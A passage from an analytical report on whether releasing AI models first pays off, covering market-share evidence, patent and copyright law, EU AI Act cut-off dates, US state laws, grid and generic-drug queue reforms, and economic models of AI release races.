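The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play the race caused. An unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in every round, whatever the rival did, so some players may have chosen it for that reason alone. Every pair competed for the same 100 points, and the loser never received a share. Testing whether a smaller reward for being first makes people more careful would require changing how pairs divide the prize while keeping the risk and the points for each round the same.

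## How much does the AI market reward the first to release?

In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, the loser got no share of the prize. An AI company that releases second can still win customers, so its incentive to hurry depends on how much it loses by releasing later. If a company releases early, customers may get used to its product, store their history in it, or build their own software around it. The company may also learn from what its users do, and find it easier to attract investors and staff and to get computing power.

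A company that wins customers by having a better model has less reason to rush than one that wins them by releasing first, because more time might improve the model.

### Habit and brand

OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced most consumers to AI assistants. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues studied phone-app data on seven assistants in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*. In December 2025, ChatGPT still had about 79 percent of their daily users, while Google's Gemini had about 12 percent and Anthropic's Claude had under 1 percent. ChatGPT's users also came back more often. On a given day, 43.5 percent of its monthly users opened the app, compared with 17 percent for Gemini.

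That could be habit, or people could prefer ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) offers some evidence of habit from a survey that drew 388 responses in late 2025. Among the 170 users who gave complete answers, 82 percent had used at least two chat services in the previous six months, and 53 percent had used at least three. But the 100 people whose first AI service was ChatGPT gave it an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who came to it from another service gave it 2.82. That gap is larger than the standard deviation of all the ChatGPT ratings (1.10).

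The gap probably exaggerates the effect of coming first. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, so their low ratings are missing. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about 80 percent of their respondents used AI daily. Casual users may be less likely to try a second service.

Even if the effect is real, it benefits the company that reaches a person first, which may not be the first to release. Google, for example, can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine or office software.

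### Stored history and connected software

An assistant that remembers a user's past conversations and preferences is harder to leave. Businesses also find it harder to switch once they have connected AI tools to their own systems, set permissions, and written tests suited to one model's behaviour. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga describes these obstacles to switching as a first-mover advantage of the US labs. They grow as customers use a product, so an early start helps a lab keep its customers.

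Nobody in this literature has measured switching costs directly, but Taboga points to prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their owners can distribute, handled about 80 percent of its traffic. Closed models cost around six times as much as open-weight models, which anyone can download, and open-weight models performed about 90 percent as well. Customers may have paid more to avoid switching, or because they thought the extra performance and reliability were worth the price.

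Many of them did switch once the alternatives improved. Closed models from the four leading US labs fell from 64 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, although their total use grew almost fortyfold. Their share of spending was probably higher, because open-weight models are cheaper. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

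Most applications on OpenRouter use one model at a time, but they can still replace it often. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 36 percent used two or more models in a month. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that a frontier model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 percent in a year. Most of that loss happens inside applications that keep running, and rivals' newer models take about four fifths of it.

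How quickly a frontier model loses share depends on the task. Its share of programming traffic halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play traffic in seven months, while its share of translation traffic does not fall. OpenRouter also attracts developers who want to be able to switch models, which they can do by changing one line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts and thoroughly tested systems probably switch more slowly.

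Consumers can try a rival without giving up their history. In early 2026, some ChatGPT users began a boycott over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, 2026). Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's co-authors, said Anthropic's active users rose sharply while OpenAI's stayed roughly flat (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum*, 2026).

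### Learning from users

A company with many users can improve its models by training on their conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction. Rivals can't buy these records, so a company that gains users early could end up with better models than theirs.

But DeepSeek came close to the frontier with few users outside China. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) estimates that Chinese models together had 3 percent of visits to major AI sites before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

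Rivals can also learn from a model by questioning it and training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation works well, releasing a model early gives rivals training material sooner.

Taboga doubts that copying a model's answers is enough for long tasks. Suppose an imitator has a 1 percent chance of departing from the original model's path at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The imitator can't learn how to recover from the copied answers, because the original never made that mistake. Taboga considers it an open question how long an advantage in usage data lasts.

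### Investors, staff and computing power

A popular product can help a company raise money, which buys computing power and attracts researchers. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. But investors evidently cared about more than who had come first. Anthropic raised $13 billion that September at a valuation of $183 billion, though it had less than one percent of the phone-app market. Its users paid more than three times as much on average as ChatGPT's.

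Staff are a less secure advantage than computing power because they can leave and take what they know to a rival. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had to pause new subscriptions soon after it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted it. A company may get computing power by being early in a queue for electricity, but that depends on when it applies to the power company, not when it releases a model.

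### The first model that can do the job

*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, describes a narrower advantage. About 40 percent of users who first tried Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using that model five months later. Those who first tried either model later were much less likely to stay.

The proposed explanation is that some customers have a task no existing model can do. They try each new model until one works, build their software around it, and then have little reason to switch. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never attracted such customers, presumably because these models could do little that earlier ones could not.

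*The Cinderella "Glass Slipper" Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025) argues that being first is an advantage when it means being best at a pressing problem, and that the opportunity lasts only until the next strong model appears. If this is right, releasing a model before it can do the job wins no lasting customers, but when two companies are close to solving the same problem, the first to solve it has an advantage.

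When a model's first users stayed, the study inferred that the model had solved a new task, without checking what they used it for. Those users may instead have stayed because they were more committed than later users. Aubakirova and a coauthor work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in showing that AI companies can keep their customers.

A model can keep many of its first users and still lose most of its market share. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. Among frontier models still on sale a year after launch, the median model's dollar revenue had fallen only 8 percent, but much of the new spending had gone to newer models.

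### Launches in a growing market

Cohen and colleagues also examined 15 major launches between May 2023 and December 2025. In the 30 days after each launch, the total number of daily AI assistant users rose by an average of 13.7 percent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, for example, ChatGPT gained users too. Over the whole period, ChatGPT's share fell from 89 to 79 percent, but its daily users more than tripled.

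The launches may not have caused this growth. The market was already expanding, some launches came so close together that the same new users counted towards both, and general publicity about AI could have attracted people. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that some releases mainly brought in new users while others mainly took existing users from rivals.

In Haddock's terms, releasing a product into a market that grows with each launch looks more like entering a monopolised industry than racing for a plot of land, because a second company adds something for buyers. Growth also makes it easier to enter late, since there are always new customers to win. But if people tend to stay with the first assistant they try, companies have more reason to hurry while many people are still choosing.

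A successful launch doesn't guarantee lasting market share. After R1 came out, Chinese models' share of visits to AI sites jumped from 3 to 13 percent in two months. By August 2025, US models had about 93 percent of visits, leaving at most about 7 percent for Chinese models.

### How quickly rivals catch up

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on mathematics and science tests. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $60 for o1.

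The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that releasing o1 helped OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but everyone could see that the approach worked and was worth copying. Being first therefore has a disadvantage that homesteaders didn't face, because claiming a plot did not help others create more land.

Open-weight models have stayed close since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on an index of general ability when it was released, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lead of only a few months brings little reward, but a company could lose the whole lead by delaying a finished model for that long.

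### How businesses moved in 2026

At first, OpenAI benefited from ChatGPT's popularity with consumers, many of whom also wanted to use it at work. OpenAI called this a "powerful flywheel" in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). According to data from the expense-management company Ramp, about 32 percent of its US business customers paid OpenAI in April 2025, while only about 8 percent paid Anthropic.

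A year later Anthropic was ahead. The first two rows of the table come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The other rows are estimates based on how many customers paid both companies. For April, they use Ramp's finding in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that 52 percent of businesses paying either company were paying both.

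| Share of businesses paying | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.5% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Both | about 16% | about 23% |
| Only Anthropic | about 4% | about 12% |
| Only OpenAI | about 20% | about 10% |

OpenAI lost few customers overall, but the share of businesses that relied on it alone fell by about half. Many seem to have added Anthropic as a second supplier. In January, about 4 percent of each company's customers cancelled. At that monthly rate, nearly 40 percent would leave within a year.

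First-time buyers had also shifted toward Anthropic, which was winning about 70 percent of those who chose between it and OpenAI, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. If brand and habit had decided which company buyers chose, these buyers should have been the easiest for OpenAI to win.

Anthropic's lead wasn't secure either. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 percent in the first part of the third quarter, after it launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to *Financial Times* figures relayed by the software developer Simon Willison. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, a late entrant, then increased its share of Ramp's businesses from about 4 percent to 6.3 percent in October alone. By then, Anthropic had 44.8 percent and OpenAI 40.6 percent, though a revised method makes these levels hard to compare with April's.

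These figures count businesses, so a company that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. But Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that the heaviest spenders use several suppliers, so they do not appear to be locked in.

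Google and Microsoft have a stronger hold on business customers because they include AI in office software that companies already use. That advantage comes from being early in office software rather than in AI.

### Is there a finish line?

Some products become more useful to each customer as more people join, which economists call a network effect. A messaging app is worth little if your friends use another one, so an early leader can be very hard to displace. But a chatbot can answer your question just as well if nobody you know uses it. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects, and that competition in AI therefore never reaches a point where the leader is safe from rivals.

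The main exception would be an AI system that could improve itself, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that growth. If they are wrong, the advantage would go to the first company to develop such a system, which could use it internally without releasing it. This possibility is therefore a reason to hurry development, but it is a reason to hurry deployment only if the company needs the sales to pay for its research.

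Companies may race anyway if they believe a decisive lead is possible. Arbel and Tokson make this point about the United States and China, each of which sees the other's investments as a threat. Companies could also overestimate how much they would lose by coming second, as structural biologists did. Aubakirova, an investor, tells AI founders that a launch is "close to being all or nothing".

### What a month's delay costs

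The first company to release benefits most clearly from users' habits and stored history, which matter most among consumers. But the best evidence for this concerns ChatGPT, which opened a new market, and releasing one more model a month sooner is unlikely to bring a similar benefit. Developers and businesses seem to care more about which model is best for their work, and they have switched quickly when a different model became the best.

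But a company can have a reason to hurry even if its customers care only about quality, because rivals soon surpass the best model. Suppose the market share a finished model could win halves every twelve weeks as rivals improve, whether or not the model is on sale. Delaying its release by four weeks would lose the weeks when its share would have been highest, and with them about 21 percent of its total share summed over all weeks. Measured in dollars, the loss would be a smaller percentage in a growing market, where later weeks are worth more.

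The company could make up for the lost sales by using the four weeks to improve the model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about fifteen times the market share. If that holds for small improvements, a gain of less than a tenth of a standard deviation would be enough. But the paper measures capability by benchmark scores, and four weeks of safety testing might not raise them. In that case, the company would recover the lost sales only if customers were willing to pay for a safer model.

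## Which laws favour the AI developer who files, trains or deploys first?

Some laws reward whoever acts first, though often for doing something other than releasing a model. A company that delays a finished model usually keeps its legal rights, but it loses sales as its rivals improve.

The table lists the rules most likely to matter to AI developers, and two rules from other industries that lawmakers or regulators rewrote because they caused races.

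| Rule | What has to come first | What it wins | Does it reward release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Applying for the patent | Exclusive rights for up to 20 years | No |
| US copyright | Training before courts settle the law | Perhaps a model that stays in use after the law tightens | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Release before August 2, 2025 | Until August 2, 2027 to comply | Yes |
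| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Release before December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Exemption until the design changes significantly | Yes |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI-generated content | Release before August 2, 2026 | Four extra months to comply | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Release before January 1, 2026 | No transparency report for that model | Slightly |
| US grid connection, old rule | Applying to connect a power plant | An earlier and often cheaper connection | No |
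| US generic drugs, old rule | Applying to sell a copy of a drug | 180 days without other generic rivals | No |

### Patents reward filing

A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Since 2013 the United States has generally given the patent to the first inventor to apply, as most other countries already did.

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that races to patent the same idea are common, particularly in information technology. Narrow winners did more follow-on research than narrow losers, who were probably similar to them before the race, and the winners' research stayed closer to the subject of the patent. Filing first therefore seems to affect who develops a technology later, as well as who owns the original invention.

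Kitch thought this was often good. He pointed out that inventors can get a patent long before they have a product anyone would buy. A patented battery has to produce current, but it doesn't have to produce much or produce it reliably. An inventor can also claim far more than he has built. George Selden claimed the combination of an internal combustion engine with a drive train, wheels and steering, so people who later built much better cars could still infringe his patent.

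An early patent owner can coordinate work that rivals would otherwise duplicate in secret. Kitch compared this to mineral claims in the American West, where a prospector only had to find minerals at the surface, not show that they were worth mining. Barzel had suggested that governments could grant or auction exclusive rights to develop a technology. Kitch replied that patents already provide such rights and also give people a reason to look for promising technologies.

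But an early award also gives people a reason to race for it. Suppose a technology is worth 100 and costs 20 to develop. If five firms each develop it separately, they spend 100 in total, its whole value. If one firm gets a patent at the idea stage, only that firm spends the 20, so the patent is worth 80. Five equal firms would then each be willing to spend up to 16 on a one-in-five chance of having the idea first. Together they could spend 80 on the race, and the 20 for development would bring the total back to 100. Kitch's system saves money only if something limits what firms spend searching for the idea.

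Duffy (2004) argues in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* that this rivalry can benefit the public because a patent that starts earlier also expires earlier. Suppose an invention will first be profitable in 2040. An inventor without rivals could apply that year and keep exclusive rights until 2060. If competition leads the inventor to apply in 2030 instead, the patent expires in 2050, and everyone can use the invention freely ten years sooner. Consumers gain part of the profit the inventor loses. Duffy compares this to companies competing for an exclusive franchise, where competition limits what the winner can gain from its monopoly.

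Whether Duffy's race is cheaper than Barzel's depends on what inventors must do early. In Barzel's example, whoever moved first had to pay for the whole project years too soon, whereas a patent applicant may only need to write up a working idea. The economists Hopenhayn and Squintani are less optimistic, arguing that firms cut their research short because they fear a rival will patent first, and that this distorts the incentives for later research too. They note that nobody has systematically measured how important this effect is.

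Structural biologists used to leave each protein to the first team working on it, a custom that resembled Kitch's proposal. In a Jotwell review of Hill and Stein's work, the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette warns that in many fields such a rule would also keep out a better team.

None of this gives an AI company a reason to release a model early. A US patent owner doesn't have to sell anything, and a company that releases a product before applying can lose the chance to patent it. In the United States, an inventor has a year to apply after publishing or selling an invention. Europe generally allows no such delay, so the safe course is to apply before releasing.

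### Why AI companies prefer secrecy

Frontier developers don't seem to depend much on patents. Google received a US patent in 2019 on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its rivals built their businesses on transformers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, training data and training method, partly because of competition.

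A patent application has to explain how the invention works, and the patent office usually publishes the application. The company would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method inside the rival's own data centres. US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. Patents often take two years or more to be granted, by which time newer models have replaced the one that used the invention.

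A second company that independently discovers a secret method may use it too, so secrecy does not reward the first to act in the way a patent does. Secrecy can also be a reason to delay release, because a new product may show rivals what is possible, as OpenAI's o1 did.

### Training before the law was clear

US copyright law gives no special right to the first company to train a model. An early company could still gain if later rivals had to pay for the kind of work it used for free while the law was unclear. How much it gains depends on what courts make it pay afterwards and whether it can keep the model.

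In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training on books without permission was fair use, the exception that allows some copying of protected work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected books without permission would often be illegal.

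Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain its models.

Anthropic could afford the settlement, which was less than 1 percent of the $183 billion at which investors had valued the company in September 2025. Using pirated copies saved it time, but a more patient rival could have bought the same books for much less. At $30 each, 500,000 books would cost $15 million, a hundredth of the settlement, and under Alsup's ruling a company could legally scan them and train on them. Anthropic itself later bought and scanned millions of printed books.

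Companies that started early may have a more lasting advantage with material from the web. A company that copied a website when it was open to everyone may still have the copy, while a newcomer has to pay for access. Copyright law did not create that advantage, though a strict ruling against future copying could increase it.

In September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an early user of AI founded to build a legal search engine that answered questions in plain language. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, using summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to frame the memos' questions. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of these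 summaries.

Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the appeals court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS's copying of the summaries was not fair use, because ROSS used them to build a direct competitor to Westlaw and advertised itself as one. Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search tool on the same summaries. The law protected the company that first wrote the material, regardless of who first built a product with it.

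ROSS's system returned passages from existing court decisions and did not write anything new, so the ruling leaves open how the court would treat a chatbot. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) argues on behalf of copyright owners that the court's reasoning also threatens other AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a setback for fair use.

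ROSS's dispute began in 2020, and the company closed in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic survived a far larger claim because it could afford to settle. If training early is an advantage, it mainly helps companies that can afford to fight or settle a lawsuit.

### Beating a deadline instead of a rival

*Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash 2008) treats grandfathering as a kind of first possession, because people who act before a new rule get an exemption or extra time to comply, and later arrivals do not. Lawmakers may allow this to respect plans that people made under the old law or to reduce opposition to the new one.

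But if a company only has to act before a certain date, it doesn't matter whether a rival acts sooner. Suppose complying with a new law costs $10 million per model, and any model released before July 1 is exempt forever. Each month that a company moves a release forward costs it $3 million. A company that had planned to release in September would rush to finish by the end of June, but one that had planned to release in December would not. If ten companies meet the deadline, all ten are exempt, so none of them gains by releasing in May instead. Grandfathering can therefore bring forward releases that were due soon after a deadline, but it does not make companies keep moving earlier to beat each other, as Barzel's claimants did until they were acting fourteen years too early. Fishing quotas based on past catch were worse in this respect, because each extra fish caught earned a larger share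 of the quota.

Nash proposes that governments base such privileges on what people did before the plans became public, much as fisheries use control dates. He expects people to learn to anticipate this, so he also proposes that governments vary the criteria unpredictably. People may also lobby over the criteria, which he sees as a second race.

### The EU's cut-off dates

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages after August 1, 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes all frontier language models, began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers of models released after that date had to comply at once, but those whose models were already on the market have until August 2, 2027. Companies knew the cut-off a year ahead and could plan around it.

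The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers increased this advantage. They treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as a single model, and apply the extra time to that model for its whole life. A company could therefore have released a rough version in July 2025, kept improving it, and still had until 2027 to comply, which would be a direct reason to release a model before it was ready.

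A more permanent concession also exempts developers of early models from retraining them, or making them unlearn material, when that is impossible or disproportionately hard. Developers must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policies and training data summaries. A company that collected its data carelessly before the cut-off may therefore avoid some of the work that a later company has to do.

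Delayed enforcement reduces the benefit. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2, 2026, so models released after the cut-off also had a year without penalties. The extra time therefore matters most between August 2026 and August 2027. Fines can now reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By then, many of the early models will have few users. If complying cost $1 million a month, a company that replaced its model after eight months would save $8 million from the two extra years, rather than the full $24 million. A developer that releases any new model has to set up procedures to comply, and can often use them for its older models at little extra cost. The Commission also promised particular consideration for companies that had not released a model in the most heavily regulated class before August 2025, which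 favours newcomers.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models but changed the rules for two other groups.

The larger change delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or schools use to assess students. These rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

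Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

This exemption is the strongest reward for early release in any of these laws, but a company that regularly makes major improvements to its system would soon lose it. The company might keep selling an outdated system to avoid the rules, which would be a different problem from premature deployment. The exemption applies to systems built for particular uses, so it matters more to a company that sells hiring software than to the developer of the model inside it.

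The other change gave companies more time to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Those with systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed six months, Parliament wanted three, and negotiators settled on four. The final law came into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies then had six days to release a system in time to qualify, though they had known since November 2025 that some extension was likely.

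The same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began on December 2, 2026 and has no exemption for systems already on the market, which shows that lawmakers can avoid rewarding early release when they think the harm is serious enough.

### Did companies hurry to beat the dates?

There is no direct evidence that any company released a model earlier because of the EU's rules. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, so both missed the cut-off by less than a week. A company that valued the extra time highly would probably have tried harder to finish in July. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it built GPT-5 from the same initial training run as an earlier model. If it did, the date may not have mattered for GPT-5.

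A better test would compare the number of releases just before and after the cut-off with the number in the same weeks of other years. Unusually many releases in July and unusually few in August would suggest that companies had hurried. Even then, the extra releases could be small updates or products that were ready anyway.

Companies were aware of the dates. Before the cut-off, *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, pointed out that grandfathering could help businesses that modify other companies' models, if both the original and modified versions were on the market in time. But many companies tried to postpone the deadline. Reuters' *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) reports that groups representing Google's owner Alphabet, Meta, the French AI company Mistral and others asked for a delay of years. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes business leaders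 who wanted a two-year "clock-stop".

The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. The rules for high-risk systems later were, officially because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A company that had rushed out a high-risk system to beat the original deadline would have hurried for nothing, so companies that expect delays have less reason to rush.

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than a set date. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates help a company prepare to comply, but they also make it easier to time a release to avoid complying.

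### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has required transparency reports for new or substantially modified frontier models since January 1, 2026. Releasing a model before that date avoided the report, but this was a small reward because leading developers were already publishing similar documents. The law's safety framework and incident reporting requirements apply to the developer, so releasing a model early does not avoid them.

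New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Entering the market before 2027 does not exempt a company from these duties.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that rushed out a model in 2027 might avoid some scrutiny of how it prepared that release, but the 2028 audit would still cover its practices at that time.

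California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This tends to favour newcomers over established companies, the reverse of grandfathering. The threshold could give a small company a reason to release a model before its revenue passes $500 million, but few companies would give up much revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework.

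### From first-come to first-ready on the power grid

AI companies also compete for electricity. In the United States, developers of new power plants must ask the grid operator to study what connecting the plant would require. Operators traditionally studied these requests in the order they arrived.

Suppose a power line has room for another 200 megawatts, and three developers each want to connect a 100-megawatt plant. The first two can use the spare room for free, but the third needs a new line and must pay $30 million for it. Being second instead of third is worth $30 million, and applying costs very little, so developers apply before they have land, customers or money. Some apply for several sites and later drop most of them. When an applicant withdraws, the grid operator may have to repeat its studies of everyone behind it in the queue.

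By the end of 2022, more than 10,000 projects with a combined capacity of over 2,000 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in its Order No. 2023. The order, issued in July 2023, replaced "first-come, first-served" with "first-ready, first-served". Grid operators now collect applications during a set period and study them together. Everyone in the group has equal priority, and developers share the cost of new lines according to how much each project contributes to the need for them. In the example, each developer would pay $10 million and would gain nothing by applying a day before the others.

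Applicants must also show that they control most of the land they need, and they must pay larger deposits. They may owe a penalty if their withdrawal harms other projects. These rules make it expensive to hold a place for a plant that may never be built. They also shift some of the competition to getting land and money early. A project in this year's group still goes ahead of one in next year's.

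Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,600 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2023 and about 2,300 a year later. Some grid operators had begun similar reforms before FERC's order, and developers had other reasons to withdraw, so the order accounts for at most part of the fall.

The order applies to power plants, including many that could supply data centres. A data centre that buys electricity from the grid has to apply to its local utility, and developers can cause the same problem there by requesting far more power than they will use. In 2025, Ohio regulators let the utility AEP Ohio require large new data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they had requested, even if they used less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the earlier requests had evidently come from developers holding a place in case they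 needed it.

### When drug companies camped outside a regulator

A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug. Under a 1984 law, the first company that applied to sell a copy and challenged the brand's patents could win 180 days in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not approve generics from companies that challenged the patents later. For a popular drug, this could be very profitable.

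For a drug with a new active ingredient, the law usually barred such applications until four years after the FDA had approved the drug. As in Oklahoma, everyone knew when and where the race would start. Companies sent people to wait outside the FDA's building, and some camped there for more than three weeks.

The FDA ended this in July 2003 by treating everyone who applied on the first day as first, and Congress put a similar rule into law that December. Suppose the 180 days were worth $60 million to a single company. Under the old rule, applying an hour before a rival could be worth all of that. If four companies apply on the same first day under the new rule, each gets at most a quarter. Applying an hour earlier makes no difference, and the FDA won't accept an application a day earlier.

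Sharing the reward stopped the camping but gave more companies a reason to apply. If each application and the lawsuit that follows cost $10 million, six companies could enter before their combined costs reached $60 million. The 1901 land lottery had the same weakness. But generic companies, unlike settlers, compete on price, so patients pay less when more companies enter. Lower prices also shrink the reward, so fewer than six might apply.

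Some companies had won the 180 days of exclusivity and then delayed their own generic, sometimes because the brand's owner paid them to, which kept other generics off the market. Under the 2003 law, a company can also lose its exclusivity if it takes too long to start selling. California's mining camps had a similar rule for miners who left their claims idle.

A rule that rewards being first pushes companies to sell sooner, which could be dangerous if the product is untested. Generic drugs carry less of this risk because the FDA has to approve each one before it goes on sale, however early the company applied.

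## What do economic models of AI races predict?

Most formal models of AI races build on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In that model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team decides when to release a product or reacts to what a rival has done. Economists have since added those choices to models of AI races, and they disagree about what would slow a race.

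### Two firms choose a release date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies Barzel's argument about preemption to two AI firms. After a firm has worked on its model for t years, the model's quality is 1 − e^(−γt), which rises from 0 towards 1 at a speed set by γ. The first firm to release permanently gets a share α of the market and the other gets the rest. If both release at the same time, each gets half. A firm's payoff is its market share times the quality of its model at release, discounted at a rate r.

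Qi's main example sets α at 0.7, γ at 1 and the discount rate r at 0.1. A firm without rivals keeps working until its model's rate of improvement falls to the discount rate, 10 percent a year. That takes ln((γ + r)/r)/γ = 2.40 years, when quality has reached 0.91.

A firm with a rival may come second if it waits. The second firm has no reason to hurry, so it releases at 2.40 years, as it would without a rival, and its 30 percent of the market is worth 0.215. The leader gets 70 percent of the market, but with a worse model. Leading is worth less than 0.215 before 0.38 years and more than that for some time afterwards. If either firm planned to lead later than 0.38 years, its rival would release earlier, so the first release comes after only 0.38 years (about four and a half months), with a quality of 0.32.

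| What the firm does | Value of the whole market | Firm's share | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads at 0.38 years | 0.307 | 70% | 0.215 |
| Follows at 2.40 years | 0.715 | 30% | 0.215 |
| Releases at 0.38 years together with its rival | 0.307 | 50% | 0.153 |

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38 years. But if they did, each would get 0.153, and either could get 0.215 by waiting (last row), so they would not both release then. Instead, one firm releases first and the other follows two years later, as in the 1985 model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole that Qi adapts.

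This model predicts a long gap between releases, which undermines one of Qi's predictions, that rivals' releases will cluster. Qi cites the four frontier models that appeared within days of each other in November 2025. Competition may still have caused that cluster.

The error also affects Qi's estimate of the damage. In the example, each release harms outsiders by (1 − q)², where q is the quality of the model, and the firms ignore this harm. Society does best if both firms release at 2.64 years, which is worth 0.71. Qi calculates a value of −0.59 if both release at 0.38 years. The same formula gives about 0.06 if one firm releases at 0.38 years and the other at 2.40. The race still destroys nearly all the value, but the loss is half as large as Qi's figure.

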